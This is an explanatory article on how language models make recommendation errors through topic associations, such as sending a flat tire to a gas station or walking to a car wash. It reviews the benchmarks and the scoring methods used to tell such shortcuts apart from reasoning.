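# Category-level association shortcuts in language model recommendations and how they arise in representations

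## What is a category-level association shortcut?

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. People now ask chat assistants built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, for practical advice, including where to go with a problem. One way this advice goes wrong is through a *category-level association shortcut*, in which the model recommends a kind of place or thing because it is associated with the topic of the question, without checking that it meets the need.

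In the standard example, someone with a punctured tire asks whether to go to the gas station around the corner or to a mechanic across town, and the model recommends the gas station. Gas stations and tires are both associated with cars. However, many gas stations offer fuel, snacks and an air pump but have no employee who can patch a tire.

There are two ways to answer that question. One follows associated topics, from tire to car to gas station. The other starts from what the driver wants done and depends on whether the business repairs tires. An *association shortcut* is an answer reached only through associated topics. The condition that the answer must meet is a *hidden constraint*, because the driver never states it. More specifically, it is a *scope constraint*, meaning that the business must actually offer the service. The *salient cue* is the part of the prompt that pulls toward the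 wrong answer. Here it is the car-related name "gas station", and the short distance adds to the pull.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the gas station example in their Heuristic Override Benchmark, a set of 500 everyday prompts about tempting cues and unstated conditions. The phrase "category-level associations" comes from an appendix to the paper's first version, which suggests that a "gas station" seems fit to fix car problems because it sounds car-related. The appendix also places these associations deep in language models' representations, but this is conjecture, because Li and colleagues measured answers and their probabilities and did not examine internal states.

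### Words, kinds and themes

A *word-level association* is a learned link between particular words. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of relativity and Einstein. Text about special relativity mentions Albert Einstein so often that a model choosing between Einstein and Enrico Fermi may answer "Einstein" even when the description says the physicist did *not* formulate special relativity.

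A *category-level association* links a kind of thing to a broad topic, such as gas stations to cars or pharmacies to illness. It does not require any particular pair of words to have occurred together. A model could associate a gas station with car problems even if the station's name never appeared in the training text, as long as the model represents it as a gas station. In the tire question, category-level and word-level associations are hard to distinguish, because the words "gas station" and "car" also appear together very often.

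"Category" is a slightly misleading word for this shortcut. Psychologists distinguish *taxonomic* relations, which rest on shared features or membership in the same kind, from *thematic* relations, which hold between things that occur in the same event or scene. Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural underpinnings of thematic and taxonomic processing in indirect semantic priming*, illustrate the first with car and truck and the second with car and gasoline. *Co-activation of Taxonomic and Thematic Relations in Spoken Word Comprehension* uses mouse and dog for the first and mouse and cheese for the second. A gas station and a tire shop are taxonomically related, since both are businesses. Tire and car, or car and gas station, are thematic pairs. So the shortcut, at least as Li and colleagues describe it, relies mostly on thematic relations. Calling thematically related things a category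 has some precedent. *Different influences on lexical priming for integrative, thematic, and taxonomic relations* cites an argument that chalk and blackboard can make a more coherent category than chalk and marker, although chalk and blackboard are linked by complementary roles and share hardly any features.

The mistake could also be taxonomic, where a model infers that a gas station repairs tires because tire shops do and a gas station is similar to a tire shop. Language models do draw inferences roughly like this. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) reports that when models were tested on whether they extend a property from one thing to another, their answers depended on both category membership and how similar the two things were. The correlation with similarity was 0.59 to 0.68 on one measure and 0.26 to 0.42 on another, so the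 size of the effect depends considerably on the measure. We can't tell from Li and colleagues' gas-station prompts whether a model made this taxonomic inference or the thematic one.

Language models in particular can be expected to confuse category membership with thematic association, because they learn from which words occur together, and words related in either way tend to do so. *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) says that models built on word co-occurrence often fail to distinguish the two, and uses this to motivate a test. The test compares a word's vector (its list of numbers inside the model) with the vectors of a same-category word, a thematic associate and an unrelated word, and counts the model correct if the same-category word is closest. Older benchmarks are not much help in distinguishing the two relations. *Disentangling Similarity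 and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026) reports that the widely used word lists WordSim-353 and MEN measure broad relatedness, which includes thematic pairs such as doctor and hospital as well as near-synonyms.

People also make thematic associations. Xiao and colleagues showed 19 students a brand name and then a string of letters, and asked whether the string was a real word. After "Boeing", the students responded faster to taxonomic relatives such as "helicopter" and thematic ones such as "suitcase" than to unrelated words such as "shirt". Only the thematic relatives and the brand's core products also reduced the N400, a brain response that tends to be larger when a word is harder to fit into its context. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people retrieve thematic relations more readily than taxonomic ones. The sample is small, and the two kinds of relation overlap in practice. On a seven-point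 scale, raters gave the thematic products an average of 4.14 for *taxonomic* similarity, compared with 1.93 for unrelated products.

This work provides terms more than evidence about machines. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) found similarities between the word associations of people and language models, but also large differences among models in how well they reproduce the variety of human responses.

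### When an association becomes a shortcut

The association between gas stations and cars is true, and it gives the right answer to most questions in which it comes up, such as where to buy fuel, find a car wash on the highway, or put air in a soft tire. The last example differs from the puncture in only one detail, but the gas station is the better answer for a soft tire. A system without such associations would have to search every business in town for every request.

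The association becomes a shortcut when the model uses it in place of the check. We can't tell from the answer alone whether this happened, because it depends on how the model produced the answer. "Go to the mechanic" is correct for the puncture, but mechanics are also associated with cars, perhaps more strongly than gas stations are, so a model could reach the right answer from this association alone.

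A model may also make a bad recommendation because it lacks a relevant fact, not because it took a shortcut. If nothing in its training conveyed that many gas stations do not patch tires, recommending a gas station for a tire repair is a reasonable guess, and the remedy is to give the model better information.

The model may instead have the fact but not use it. For example, it may recommend a gas station for fixing a puncture even though it answers no when asked directly whether gas stations usually repair punctures. Hu and colleagues call this *inference misalignment*, a mismatch between the answer that the prompt supports and the answer that strong learned associations favor. They look for it by asking about the underlying facts in separate short questions. They call their evidence behavioral, since an inconsistency between two answers shows that something went wrong between fact and recommendation,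 but not where inside the model it happened.

Finally, the question may be ambiguous. Some gas stations have a workshop, and "a problem with my tire" may mean low pressure. Li and colleagues found similar problems when they had people judge the answers to a later set of prompts. They dropped a scenario that assumed a jewelry store cannot replace a watch battery, because many can, and the raters' average confidence was 2.8 out of 5. They dropped another because household bleach does work for chlorinating a pool. The tire question is open to the same objection. A model that recommends a gas station without knowing which one the driver has in mind may have guessed poorly about the facts, which is a different failure from skipping the check.

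### How a language model arrives at an answer

Software first splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers (often several thousand) learned in training. A stack of *layers*, dozens in a large model, then revises these lists one layer at a time. A token's *hidden state* at a given layer is its list of numbers at that layer.

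A layer contains two kinds of parts. *Attention heads* move information between positions in the text, so the hidden state at the end of the question can include information from "tire" and "gas station" earlier in the text. *Feed-forward layers*, also called MLPs (for multilayer perceptron), transform the information at each position separately. Both add their output to the hidden state, which is therefore a running sum. If a model computes both an association and a check on whether the business repairs tires, both are added to the same list of numbers, and nothing in the architecture labels which is which.

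The model uses the final hidden state at the last position to compute a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of these values. Because this sum is the same for every token, the difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities. This difference is the *log-odds* of one token against the other.

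Take a made-up case in which each answer is a single token, with a logit of 4.2 for the gas station and 3.0 for the mechanic:

$$\log p(\text{gas station}) - \log p(\text{mechanic}) = 4.2 - 3.0 = 1.2$$

Since *e* to the power 1.2 is about 3.3, the model favors the gas station by 3.3 to 1. If these are the only two possible answers, their probabilities are 77% and 23%. A model that always outputs its top choice will recommend the gas station every time, while one that samples from the probabilities will recommend the mechanic in nearly a quarter of its replies. It is therefore hard to tell from one reply how close the two probabilities were, so researchers prefer to use the log-odds when they can get them. The *decision score* is the log-odds of the shortcut answer over the answer that respects the constraint, and it is positive when the model favors the shortcut.

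Suppose further that the link between gas stations and cars adds 2.0 to the score and the information that gas stations seldom patch tires subtracts 0.8, giving the 1.2. The model represents this information, and it lowers the score, but not by enough to change the recommendation. If it subtracted 2.8 instead, the score would be −0.8 and the gas station's probability would fall to 31%. So when people say the model ignored the constraint, they can mean that the constraint had no effect or that its effect was too small, and the recommendation is the same in both cases.

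Real scores can be far more lopsided. On a question about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, six of the models that Li and colleagues tested favored the wrong answer by average scores of +2.2 to +13.8, which correspond to odds between nine to one and about a million to one.

### Where the idea comes from

The worry that a system gives right answers for the wrong reasons is older than computers. A well-known example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its handler. Language researchers found the same pattern in models trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. These models relied on words like "not" and "never" because contradictions in the training data contained them more often. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced test sentences on which such cues, including heavy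 word overlap between the two sentences, point to the wrong answer. The term *shortcut learning* became common after a 2020 paper of that title by Geirhos and colleagues on neural networks in general.

Most of this early work concerned single words or other surface features. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the known shortcuts in text classification into three classes (occurrence, style and concept), with seven types in total. It treats category words as a separate type from single terms and sets of synonyms.

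Their experiment shows why the separation is worth making. They took Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops and added a sentence such as "I wrote this review in Tokyo" to the start of each. In the training data, the sentence was more likely to name a country, rather than a city, when the star rating was higher. They then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict the rating, and tested it on reviews that followed this pattern and reviews that reversed it. They did the same with the word "honestly", with 15 phrases of similar meaning, and with a second dataset of short texts labeled by emotion.

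| Planted cue | Yelp, pattern kept | Yelp, pattern reversed | Emotions, pattern kept | Emotions, pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "honestly" | 63.4% | 36.4% | 91.4% | 20.3% |
| One of 15 synonyms | 63.5% | 44.8% | 91.0% | 50.2% |
| A country or a city | 65.0% | 38.1% | 91.5% | 33.7% |

The category cue and the single word each lowered BERT's accuracy on the Yelp reviews by about 27 percentage points. None of the countries and cities in the test reviews had appeared in the training reviews, so BERT could not have memorized which names went with which rating and must have learned the link at the level of the category. Zhou and colleagues also tested Llama models from 2023 and 2024 and found that larger models were not always more robust.

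The gas station example differs greatly from Zhou and colleagues' experiment. They used countries, which form a taxonomic category, and planted a link that was irrelevant to the rating. The link between gas stations and cars comes from ordinary text and is accurate and relevant to the question. The constraint also differs. Li and colleagues point out that theirs is never stated, so the model has to infer it from the goal. Zhou and colleagues could expose their shortcut by reversing the pattern in the test data. Researchers can't reverse the real association between gas stations and cars, so a test of the tire question has to keep it and change what the driver needs.

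## How can a shortcut be told apart from reasoning?

The best-measured error similar to the gas station error involves a car wash. According to Li and colleagues, on February 15, 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four leading models about a car that needed washing and a car wash 50 meters away, and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home, unwashed. The hidden constraint is a *presence constraint*, meaning that an object (here, the car) has to be at the destination. The salient cue is the short distance, which would be a good reason to walk on almost any other errand.

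In the car wash question, the cue for the wrong answer is a distance, not a kind of business, so the question provides little direct evidence about category-level associations. It is useful for studying the tire question mostly as a source of methods. It has two one-word answers, and researchers can strengthen or weaken the cue by changing a number, which is hard to do with a name like "gas station".

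### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

Four days after the Mastodon post, Wunderlich published *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, with results from Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service. Each model got the question with no other instructions and had to choose "drive" or "walk" and write a reason. On a single try, 11 of the 53 said drive. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five said drive every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4), 33 never did, and the other 15 gave both answers.

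The written reasons show why counting right answers isn't enough. Two of the 11 models that passed the single try were Sonar and Sonar Pro, from the search company Perplexity. Their stated reason for driving the 50 meters was that it pollutes less than producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking. On the ten later tries, Sonar's answers contained the same argument every time but recommended walking.

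The often-cited human comparison comes from the same page. Wunderlich had Rapidata, a company that collects quick judgments from mobile app users, ask 10,000 people the question with the same two choices and no further context, and 71.5% said drive. Wunderlich describes these people as having "two buttons and no time to think", so the figure probably underestimates how many people would choose to drive if they actually had a dirty car to wash.

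Seven of the 53 models did better over their ten tries than the human figure of 71.5%, and GPT-5 came close with seven out of ten. The human figure is the share of people who said "drive" when each answered once, while GPT-5's is how often a single model said it. The human figure therefore doesn't show that a typical person would change their answer three times in ten.

### Scoring without an answer

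Li and colleagues measured how close each decision was by computing the decision score *s* for seven open-weight models, where a positive score favors walking and a negative one favors driving. They added the word "Final:" where the model's reply would begin and read off the probability of each answer word coming next. They summed over different ways of splitting a word into tokens, such as with and without a leading space. The model generates no text, so the same prompt always gives the same score and only changes in wording can alter it. They used six phrasings with the car wash 100 meters away.

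Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings. The seventh, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six, with an average score of −2.4.

In Wunderlich's test, however, GPT-OSS-120B answered "drive" in only one of ten tries. The two tests used different wording and distances, and Wunderlich required a written reason, whereas Li and colleagues read the probabilities before the model could write one. Neither test shows which difference mattered. Because the result depends on how someone asks and scores the car wash question, we should be careful about saying that a model "knows" the answer. The decision score measures a model's immediate leaning, but many people now use models that write out reasoning before they answer.

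### Moving the car wash

Li and colleagues next varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. As a control, they also asked at each distance about going to a coffee shop for coffee. The right answer to that question does depend on distance, because a coffee drinker doesn't need to bring a car.

If the presence constraint governs the answer, the car wash score should be negative and the same at every distance, since the car has to come along whether the trip is 10 meters or 10 kilometers. Plotted against distance, the scores form a flat line:

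$$s_{\text{wash}}(d) = -k$$

If the cue drives the answer, the car wash curve should look like the coffee curve, with the preference for walking fading as the distance grows. The mention of washing a car may still have some effect, but only by moving the whole curve by a constant amount *c*, which is negative if it favors driving:

$$s_{\text{wash}}(d) = s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + c$$

No model gave a flat curve. The correlation *r* between a model's two curves was between 0.80 and 0.97, where 1 means they rise and fall exactly in step. The car wash curve was on average 2.0 to 10.1 lower than the coffee curve. Li and colleagues sum this up as "the cue sets the decision and the constraint only shifts it".

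| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Difference at 10 m | Average shift, all distances | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −13.9 | −10.1 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −8.8 | −4.9 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −6.0 | −7.1 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −3.5 | −2.9 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −3.7 | −2.4 | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −1.9 | −2.0 | 0.94 |
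| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.0 | −2.5 | 0.92 |

The top and bottom rows show how a right answer can come from a weak preference for walking. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, strongly favors walking 10 meters for coffee, with a score of +26.7. Changing the errand to a car wash lowers the score by 13.9, the largest drop in the table, but it is still +12.8, or odds of about 360,000 to one for walking. GPT-OSS-120B barely favors walking 10 meters even for coffee (+0.9). The car wash lowers its score by only 3.0, but that is enough to make driving, the right answer, the favorite, with a score of −2.1, or odds of about eight to one.

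So the model that gives the right answer is the one that the errand affected less. If GPT-OSS-120B had started from Qwen3-4B's +26.7, its drop of 3.0 would have left it recommending a walk. The comparison is rough, because some models generally give more extreme probabilities than others, and a drop of 3.0 in one model may mean as much as a larger drop in another. But the sign of the score clearly depends on both how much the model favors walking in general and how much the errand changes that, and a single car wash question can't separate the two.

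Conversely, a model can give the right answer because the distance is long. Qwen3-8B starts to favor driving to the car wash at 200 meters. If the Mastodon user had lived a kilometer from the car wash, this model would probably have answered correctly without giving the constraint any more weight.

I would not lean too heavily on the correlations, though. →

Any two curves that fall steadily over the same 14 distances will correlate strongly, even if one is much flatter. For Qwen3-8B, the gap between the curves is 8.8 at 10 meters but averages only 4.9, so the errand also made this model less sensitive to distance. The correlations rule out a flat curve, but they are weaker evidence that the constraint only shifts the curve by a constant.

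In the control, GPT-OSS-20B favored walking to the coffee shop at every distance tested, including 100 kilometers. It presumably would not give that advice in a normal conversation, so its immediate score may include a general bias toward the word "walk", which came before "drive" in the prompts. Such a bias would raise both curves equally. It could change which answer wins but not the difference between the curves, so that difference is more trustworthy than the sign of either curve.

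A model's scores can follow the cue and still favor the correct option throughout. In another sweep, Li and colleagues asked six of the models about carrying a heavy purchase home over distances from 50 meters to 50 kilometers. The curves again followed their controls (*r* from 0.76 to 0.92), but four of the six models chose the workable option at every distance. The purchase's weight and bulk apparently shifted the scores enough to offset the effect of even the shortest distance.

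### Which words matter

*Occlusion* looks for the part of the prompt that drives the answer. Researchers remove or replace one part, *z*, and see how much the score changes:

$$A(z) = s(\text{prompt with } z \text{ replaced}) - s(\text{original prompt})$$

A negative value means the part had shifted the model toward walking. Li and colleagues replaced each of two parts, the goal ("get my car washed") and the distance, in three ways: with a blank, with a vaguer phrase such as "take care of something", and with a phrase that has the opposite implication, such as "buy a coffee" for the goal or "100km away from my home" for the distance.

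The first version of their paper reported that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal. The current version presents the ratio only as a qualitative ranking, because it depends so much on what replaces the original wording. For GPT-OSS-20B, the ratio is 1.3 with blanks, 2.2 with vaguer phrases and 14.7 with opposites. The original range matches the results with opposites, but leaves out GPT-OSS-120B, whose ratio with opposites is 4.2.

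The replacements for the distance and the goal aren't comparable. Changing 100 meters to 100 kilometers multiplies the distance by a thousand, but changing the goal from washing a car to buying coffee is less extreme. The vaguer distance phrase, "not far from my home", has the opposite problem because it still implies a short trip. Even so, the ranking holds up reasonably well. Distance had the larger effect in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and replacement. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B with vaguer phrases, where the goal had about twice the effect of distance.

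*Token-level attribution* applies the same idea to single words. If a model works out from "wash" and "car" together that the car must be there, then blanking either word should shift it away from driving. In the paper's first version, Li and colleagues found that the washing words pulled weakly toward driving while "car" and "vehicle" pulled toward walking, so the two effects nearly canceled. The largest effect of any single word was 5.8, compared with a maximum of 30.3 for the distance phrase. They interpreted this as closer to separate keyword associations than to combining the words into a requirement.

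That reading is plausible but uncertain. The prompt mentions a car wash again in the next sentence, so a model can often guess a blanked word, and sentences with blanks are unusual text.

### Testing in pairs

A *paired test* asks each question twice, once with the hidden constraint and once without, changing as little else as possible. Li and colleagues call the two versions Active and Removed. They define $p_A$ as the share of answers that choose the constraint-respecting action (here, driving) when the constraint applies, and $p_R$ as the share that choose the same action when it doesn't. *Selectivity* is the difference:

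$$S = p_A - p_R$$

Choosing the constraint-respecting action when nothing requires it is *over-activation*, and $p_R$ measures how often it happens.

A model that always answers "drive" scores 100% on the car wash question alone. But it also recommends driving next door for a coffee, so $p_A$ and $p_R$ are both 1 and its selectivity is zero. A model that always answers "walk", or picks between the two at random, also has a selectivity of zero.

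The decision scores at 10 meters give a less artificial example. Treating the coffee question as the Removed version, and supposing that "walk" and "drive" are the only possible answers, we can convert each score into a probability:

| Responder | $p_A$ (car wash) | $p_R$ (coffee shop) | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "drive" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Always says "walk" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
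| Qwen3-4B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Selectivity measures whether the constraint changes the choice, so a large effect that leaves the choice the same doesn't count. Qwen3-4B therefore gets the same selectivity as a model that always outputs "walk", even though the errand lowered its score by 13.9. GPT-OSS-120B has a fairly good selectivity of 0.60 even though its answers follow the distance. It already favors driving for coffee at 500 meters, so its selectivity would be lower there. A paired test catches a model that gives the cautious answer to everything, but it can't replace the sweep, which shows whether the right answer would stay the same under a stronger cue.

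Reports of selectivity should also include $p_A$ and $p_R$, because two models with the same selectivity of 0.6 can give very different advice. A model with $p_A$ of 0.6 and $p_R$ of 0 misses the constraint in four cases out of ten, while a model with $p_A$ of 1.0 and $p_R$ of 0.4 never misses it but sometimes detects it when it is absent.

A pair is also more informative when its two prompts differ only in whether the constraint applies. One early pair contrasts washing a car before a road trip with picking up a gift card at the car wash for a friend's birthday. The gift card removes the constraint, but the edit also changes the purpose, the occasion and much of the wording, any of which could affect the answer. Li and colleagues later built tighter pairs. On these, even Claude Opus 4.6, which respected every constraint that applied, over-activated in 18% of its answers.

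### Larger collections of trick questions

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *salience bias* for focusing on prominent details and missing what a task requires. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, released in July 2026, has 1,145 requests that can't work as described, each padded with numbers that suggest a calculation. Some involve a tool that lacks a needed property, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water. Others involve the wrong setting, an impossible order of events, or a substitute that no institution would accept, such as a photograph of banknotes offered as payment. In one example, which resembles the gas station error, someone wants to fuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station.

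A response passes only if it identifies the impossibility and declines to plan around it. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate, at 54.8%, and eight models were below 30%. Requests with more numbers in them had lower pass rates, which fits the idea that the numbers distract the models.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these rates don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. While building the set, they tested each draft on a strong model, kept the drafts it failed, and rewrote the ones it handled easily to hide the trap better. Every request also contains a trap, so there is no equivalent of $p_R$, and a model inclined to find fault with any plan has an advantage.

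Many failures occurred in responses that mentioned the problem. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, went along with the request in 86.2% of "trap-aware" responses. That category includes only responses that mentioned the problem and still failed in some way, so the share would be lower if it also included those that mentioned the problem and passed. Out of all requests, GLM-5.1 mentioned the problem and still complied on 44.0%, which is a different failure from failing to identify the constraint at all.

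The same selection limits their most hopeful result. Wu and colleagues took cases from four models in which the model noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked again, either pointing out the trap or asking about the underlying fact on its own. For each model, over 90% of the new answers were correct. They conclude that the models had the knowledge and the framing suppressed it. But the models had already mentioned the problem in these cases, so it is not surprising that they knew about it. The result provides little evidence about the responses that never mentioned the problem, which made up 28.6% to 60.0% of the total, depending on the model.

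Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, tested a wider range of mistakes with fewer questions, giving four Claude and four GPT models 100 short puzzles in 20 categories. Overall accuracy ranged from 39.7% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, which has the model write out reasoning first. The category closest to the car wash question, called implicit physical constraint, tied for the lowest average accuracy at 40.0%. Its puzzles include returning a rental car to an agency across the street and taking a boat to a repair dock 100 meters along the shore. Both GPT-4o models got every answer in this category wrong, and the best model got 73% right.

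Translating the questions into Chinese lowered average accuracy only from 66.6% to 64.0%, so English wording probably isn't the main cause of the errors. The category results are much less certain, because each category has only five questions. Tang describes ten runs per question but reports 300 answers per model, which is three runs, so a model's score in one category comes from 15 answers. Extended thinking raised GPT-5.4's score on physical constraints by 13.3 points, or two answers, and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 6.7 points, or one answer. The study has no human baseline and no paired version of the questions.

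### Is the question ambiguous?

The Mastodon question doesn't specify where the car is, and if it is already at the car wash, walking is right. A subtler objection is that people usually assume a question is sincere, and nobody with a car at home would sincerely ask whether to walk to a car wash. A listener may therefore reasonably assume unusual circumstances in which walking makes sense. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky describes such challenges as tests of whether a model can work out what the user intends. The 28.5% of people who chose walking give the objection some support, although some of them surely answered without thinking.

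However, ambiguity can't easily explain how lopsided the scores are. If a model would always answer "drive" when the car is at home, its probability of answering "drive" should be at least as high as the probability it assigns to the car being at home. Qwen3.5-27B had the mildest preference for walking at 10 meters among the six models that got it wrong. Its score of +2.4 gives driving a probability of about 8%, so it would have to assign a probability of at least 92% to the car already being at the car wash. For Qwen3-4B, that probability would have to be close to 100%. A model could also settle on one reading and put nearly all its weight on it, but in this case it would have settled on the less likely reading.

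The reasons models give don't fit the objection well either. Wunderlich found that the wrong answers kept citing the short distance, saved fuel and the environment, not a car that was already at the car wash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still recommended walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Written reasons are imperfect evidence, since a model can produce a reason that had no effect on its answer, as Sonar's essay about calories suggests.

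The best reply is to use questions whose answers people agree on. When Li and colleagues kept only pairs for which at least four of five raters chose the same action in each version, models still missed presence constraints more often than any other kind. The objection is stronger against another of their scenarios, in which someone with a flat tire asks whether to walk or drive to a tire shop 80 meters away. They count driving as correct, but elsewhere in their benchmark they give driving on a flat tire as an example of something a person can't do.

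### How newer models answer

Published results cover models available up to July 2026. They vary widely, and being recent or large evidently doesn't ensure that a model chooses the right action. On presence questions, Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right action every time, compared with 47% for GPT-5.4 and 28% for Llama 4 Scout.

Chris Hay, also quoted by IBM, said that the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. Wunderlich's results support this only in part. The reasoning version of Grok-4-1 output "drive" eight times out of ten, and the non-reasoning version never did. But Kimi K2 Thinking did so only two times out of ten, and Sonar Reasoning Pro never did.

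The original question is also becoming less useful as a test. Danilevsky told IBM that it no longer works because it has spread on Reddit and models have learned it. A new model that answers "drive" may have inferred that the car has to be there, or it may have learned the answer in training. Li and colleagues note that this could also inflate their own scores, though the pairs partly offset this. A model that has only learned to answer "drive" whenever a car wash comes up will also give that answer to someone going there to buy a gift card.

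## Do models recommend a business because its name fits the problem?

The car wash results are about a short distance, so they don't directly answer the tire question, which is about a name. The closest to a direct test of names is one small part of the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), the set of 500 prompts that includes the gas station example. In March 2026, Li and colleagues took this part as evidence that a car-related description makes models more likely to choose the gas station. They draw no conclusion from it in the revised version of their paper.

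### How the benchmark is built

Except for 30 controls, every HOB prompt combines one tempting cue with one hidden constraint. The four families of cues are proximity (an option is close), efficiency (it is quick), cost (it is cheap) and semantic match (its name sounds right for the problem). The five families of constraints are presence, scope, capability (one person can't carry a sofa home), validity (a car with a flat tire can't be driven) and procedural constraints (the store has already closed).

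Four cues and five constraints give 20 possible combinations, of which 15 contain prompts. The benchmark's website gives the counts on a page titled *HOB*:

| Cue | Presence | Capability | Validity | Scope | Procedural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | 40 | 35 | 35 | 20 | 30 |
| Efficiency | 20 | 40 | 35 | 30 | 30 |
| Cost | 0 | 30 | 25 | 40 | 20 |
| Semantic match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

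Only the bottom row bears on the tire question. Li and colleagues combined a fitting name only with a scope constraint, because they found no natural scenario for the other four combinations. Some may exist, though. For example, a "24-hour" pharmacy that closes on public holidays has a fitting name but fails on timing. They acknowledge that filling only one of the five cells limits what the benchmark can show about names in general.

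The scope column is more useful because it has the same kind of constraint under all four cues. The business doesn't offer the service, but it may be nearby, fast, free, or aptly named. If names misled models more than the other cues did, models should do worse on the 40 prompts with a fitting name than on the other 90.

The types of constraint overlap. When three annotators independently sorted 50 of the prompts, they disagreed most often about whether a constraint was one of scope or of capability. A gas station with no tire equipment, for example, both doesn't offer the repair and can't do it.

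Most of the 500 prompts are variations on others. According to the first version of the paper, there are 132 base scenarios, each paired with a version that leaves out the constraint. The rest are mainly versions with a stronger or weaker cue or a more explicit constraint. Li and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on each of 14 models, which gave about 70,000 answers. They used one of the 14, Qwen3-32B, to judge whether each answer was correct.

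### What the tire prompt asks

In HOB's version of the tire question, someone with a flat tire says, "The gas station nearby handles all sorts of car stuff," and asks whether to go there for the repair. The benchmark counts "no" as correct, on the grounds that most gas stations lack the equipment or skill.

The sentence about "car stuff" gives the model information as well as a cue. The driver seems to know this station and says that it does more with cars than sell fuel. A model that answers "yes" may have followed the association between gas stations and cars, or it may have believed the driver. The problem is worse in the version with the strongest cue, where the driver says "they handle everything automotive". If that is true, the station repairs tires, and the benchmark's answer is wrong.

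Only the weakest version avoids this. It tells the model just that "There's a gas station nearby", so a model that recommends the station must be relying on its associations with gas stations or its beliefs about them. This makes it the cleanest test of the shortcut in the set, though the benchmark treats it as the easy case.

In the partner prompt, which removes the constraint, the driver needs fuel, so the right answer is to go to the gas station. But this prompt also leaves out the flattering remark that the station handles all sorts of car stuff. A model might therefore change its answer because the goal is different or because the remark is missing. The pair would better isolate the effect of the goal if both prompts included the remark.

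Driving on a flat tire can ruin the wheel, which gives a model a second reason to answer no. A reply such as "no, fit your spare first" matches the benchmark's expected answer but doesn't depend on what gas stations do.

In the first version of the paper, average accuracy across the whole benchmark was highest with strong cues, at 62.8%, compared with 56.2% with medium cues and 59.6% with weak ones. If strong cues drove the errors, accuracy should have fallen as the cue got stronger. Li and colleagues suggested that even a weak cue is enough to keep a model from considering the constraint. A simpler explanation is that the wordings also differ in other ways, as the tire prompts do, so "strong" and "weak" aren't points on a single scale.

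### Making the gas station sound more like a garage

Li and colleagues also tried varying names, as they had varied distance in the car wash question. They wrote seven descriptions of the place where the driver might go, ordered from least to most related to cars. These ranged from a "small convenience store" to a "full-service car-care center", according to the *A four-stage framework* page on the project's website. The task was always to repair a flat tire, and the alternative was a mechanic. Each model received 140 prompts, 70 for this question (ten per description) and 70 for a control question.

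The six models were those from the car wash sweep, excluding GPT-OSS-120B. A positive decision score again meant that a model favored the shortcut, which here was the gas station.

As the description became more car-related, most of the models shifted toward recommending the gas station. Qwen3-4B, the smallest, had the most pronounced curve, while Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-27B stayed closer to zero, where the two answers are equally likely. Li and colleagues called this pattern a *semantic sigmoid*, after the S-shaped curve. They interpreted it as the counterpart of the distance curves, with the name determining the decision and the need for a repair having little effect. The phrase is still on the project's results page, *Leaderboard, probes, and mitigation*.

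There are two reasons why the revised paper no longer draws that conclusion.

The right answer about the car wash is the same at every distance, but the descriptions change the facts, because a convenience store and a car care center offer different services. A car care center may well repair tires, in which case a model should move toward it. At least at the far end of the scale, sound judgment would produce the same movement as a shortcut.

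The control question also helps little. Its scores in the name sweep never crossed zero, unlike most models' scores for the coffee shop, so there is no normal turning point to compare with the one in the tire question.

The seven descriptions also don't justify calling the curve a "sigmoid". Li and colleagues could space their distances evenly on a logarithmic scale because distance has units, but nobody knows whether the step from the second description to the third is as large as the step from the fifth to the sixth. The shape of the curve therefore depends partly on how the descriptions happen to be spaced and means very little, although the direction of the movement is still meaningful.

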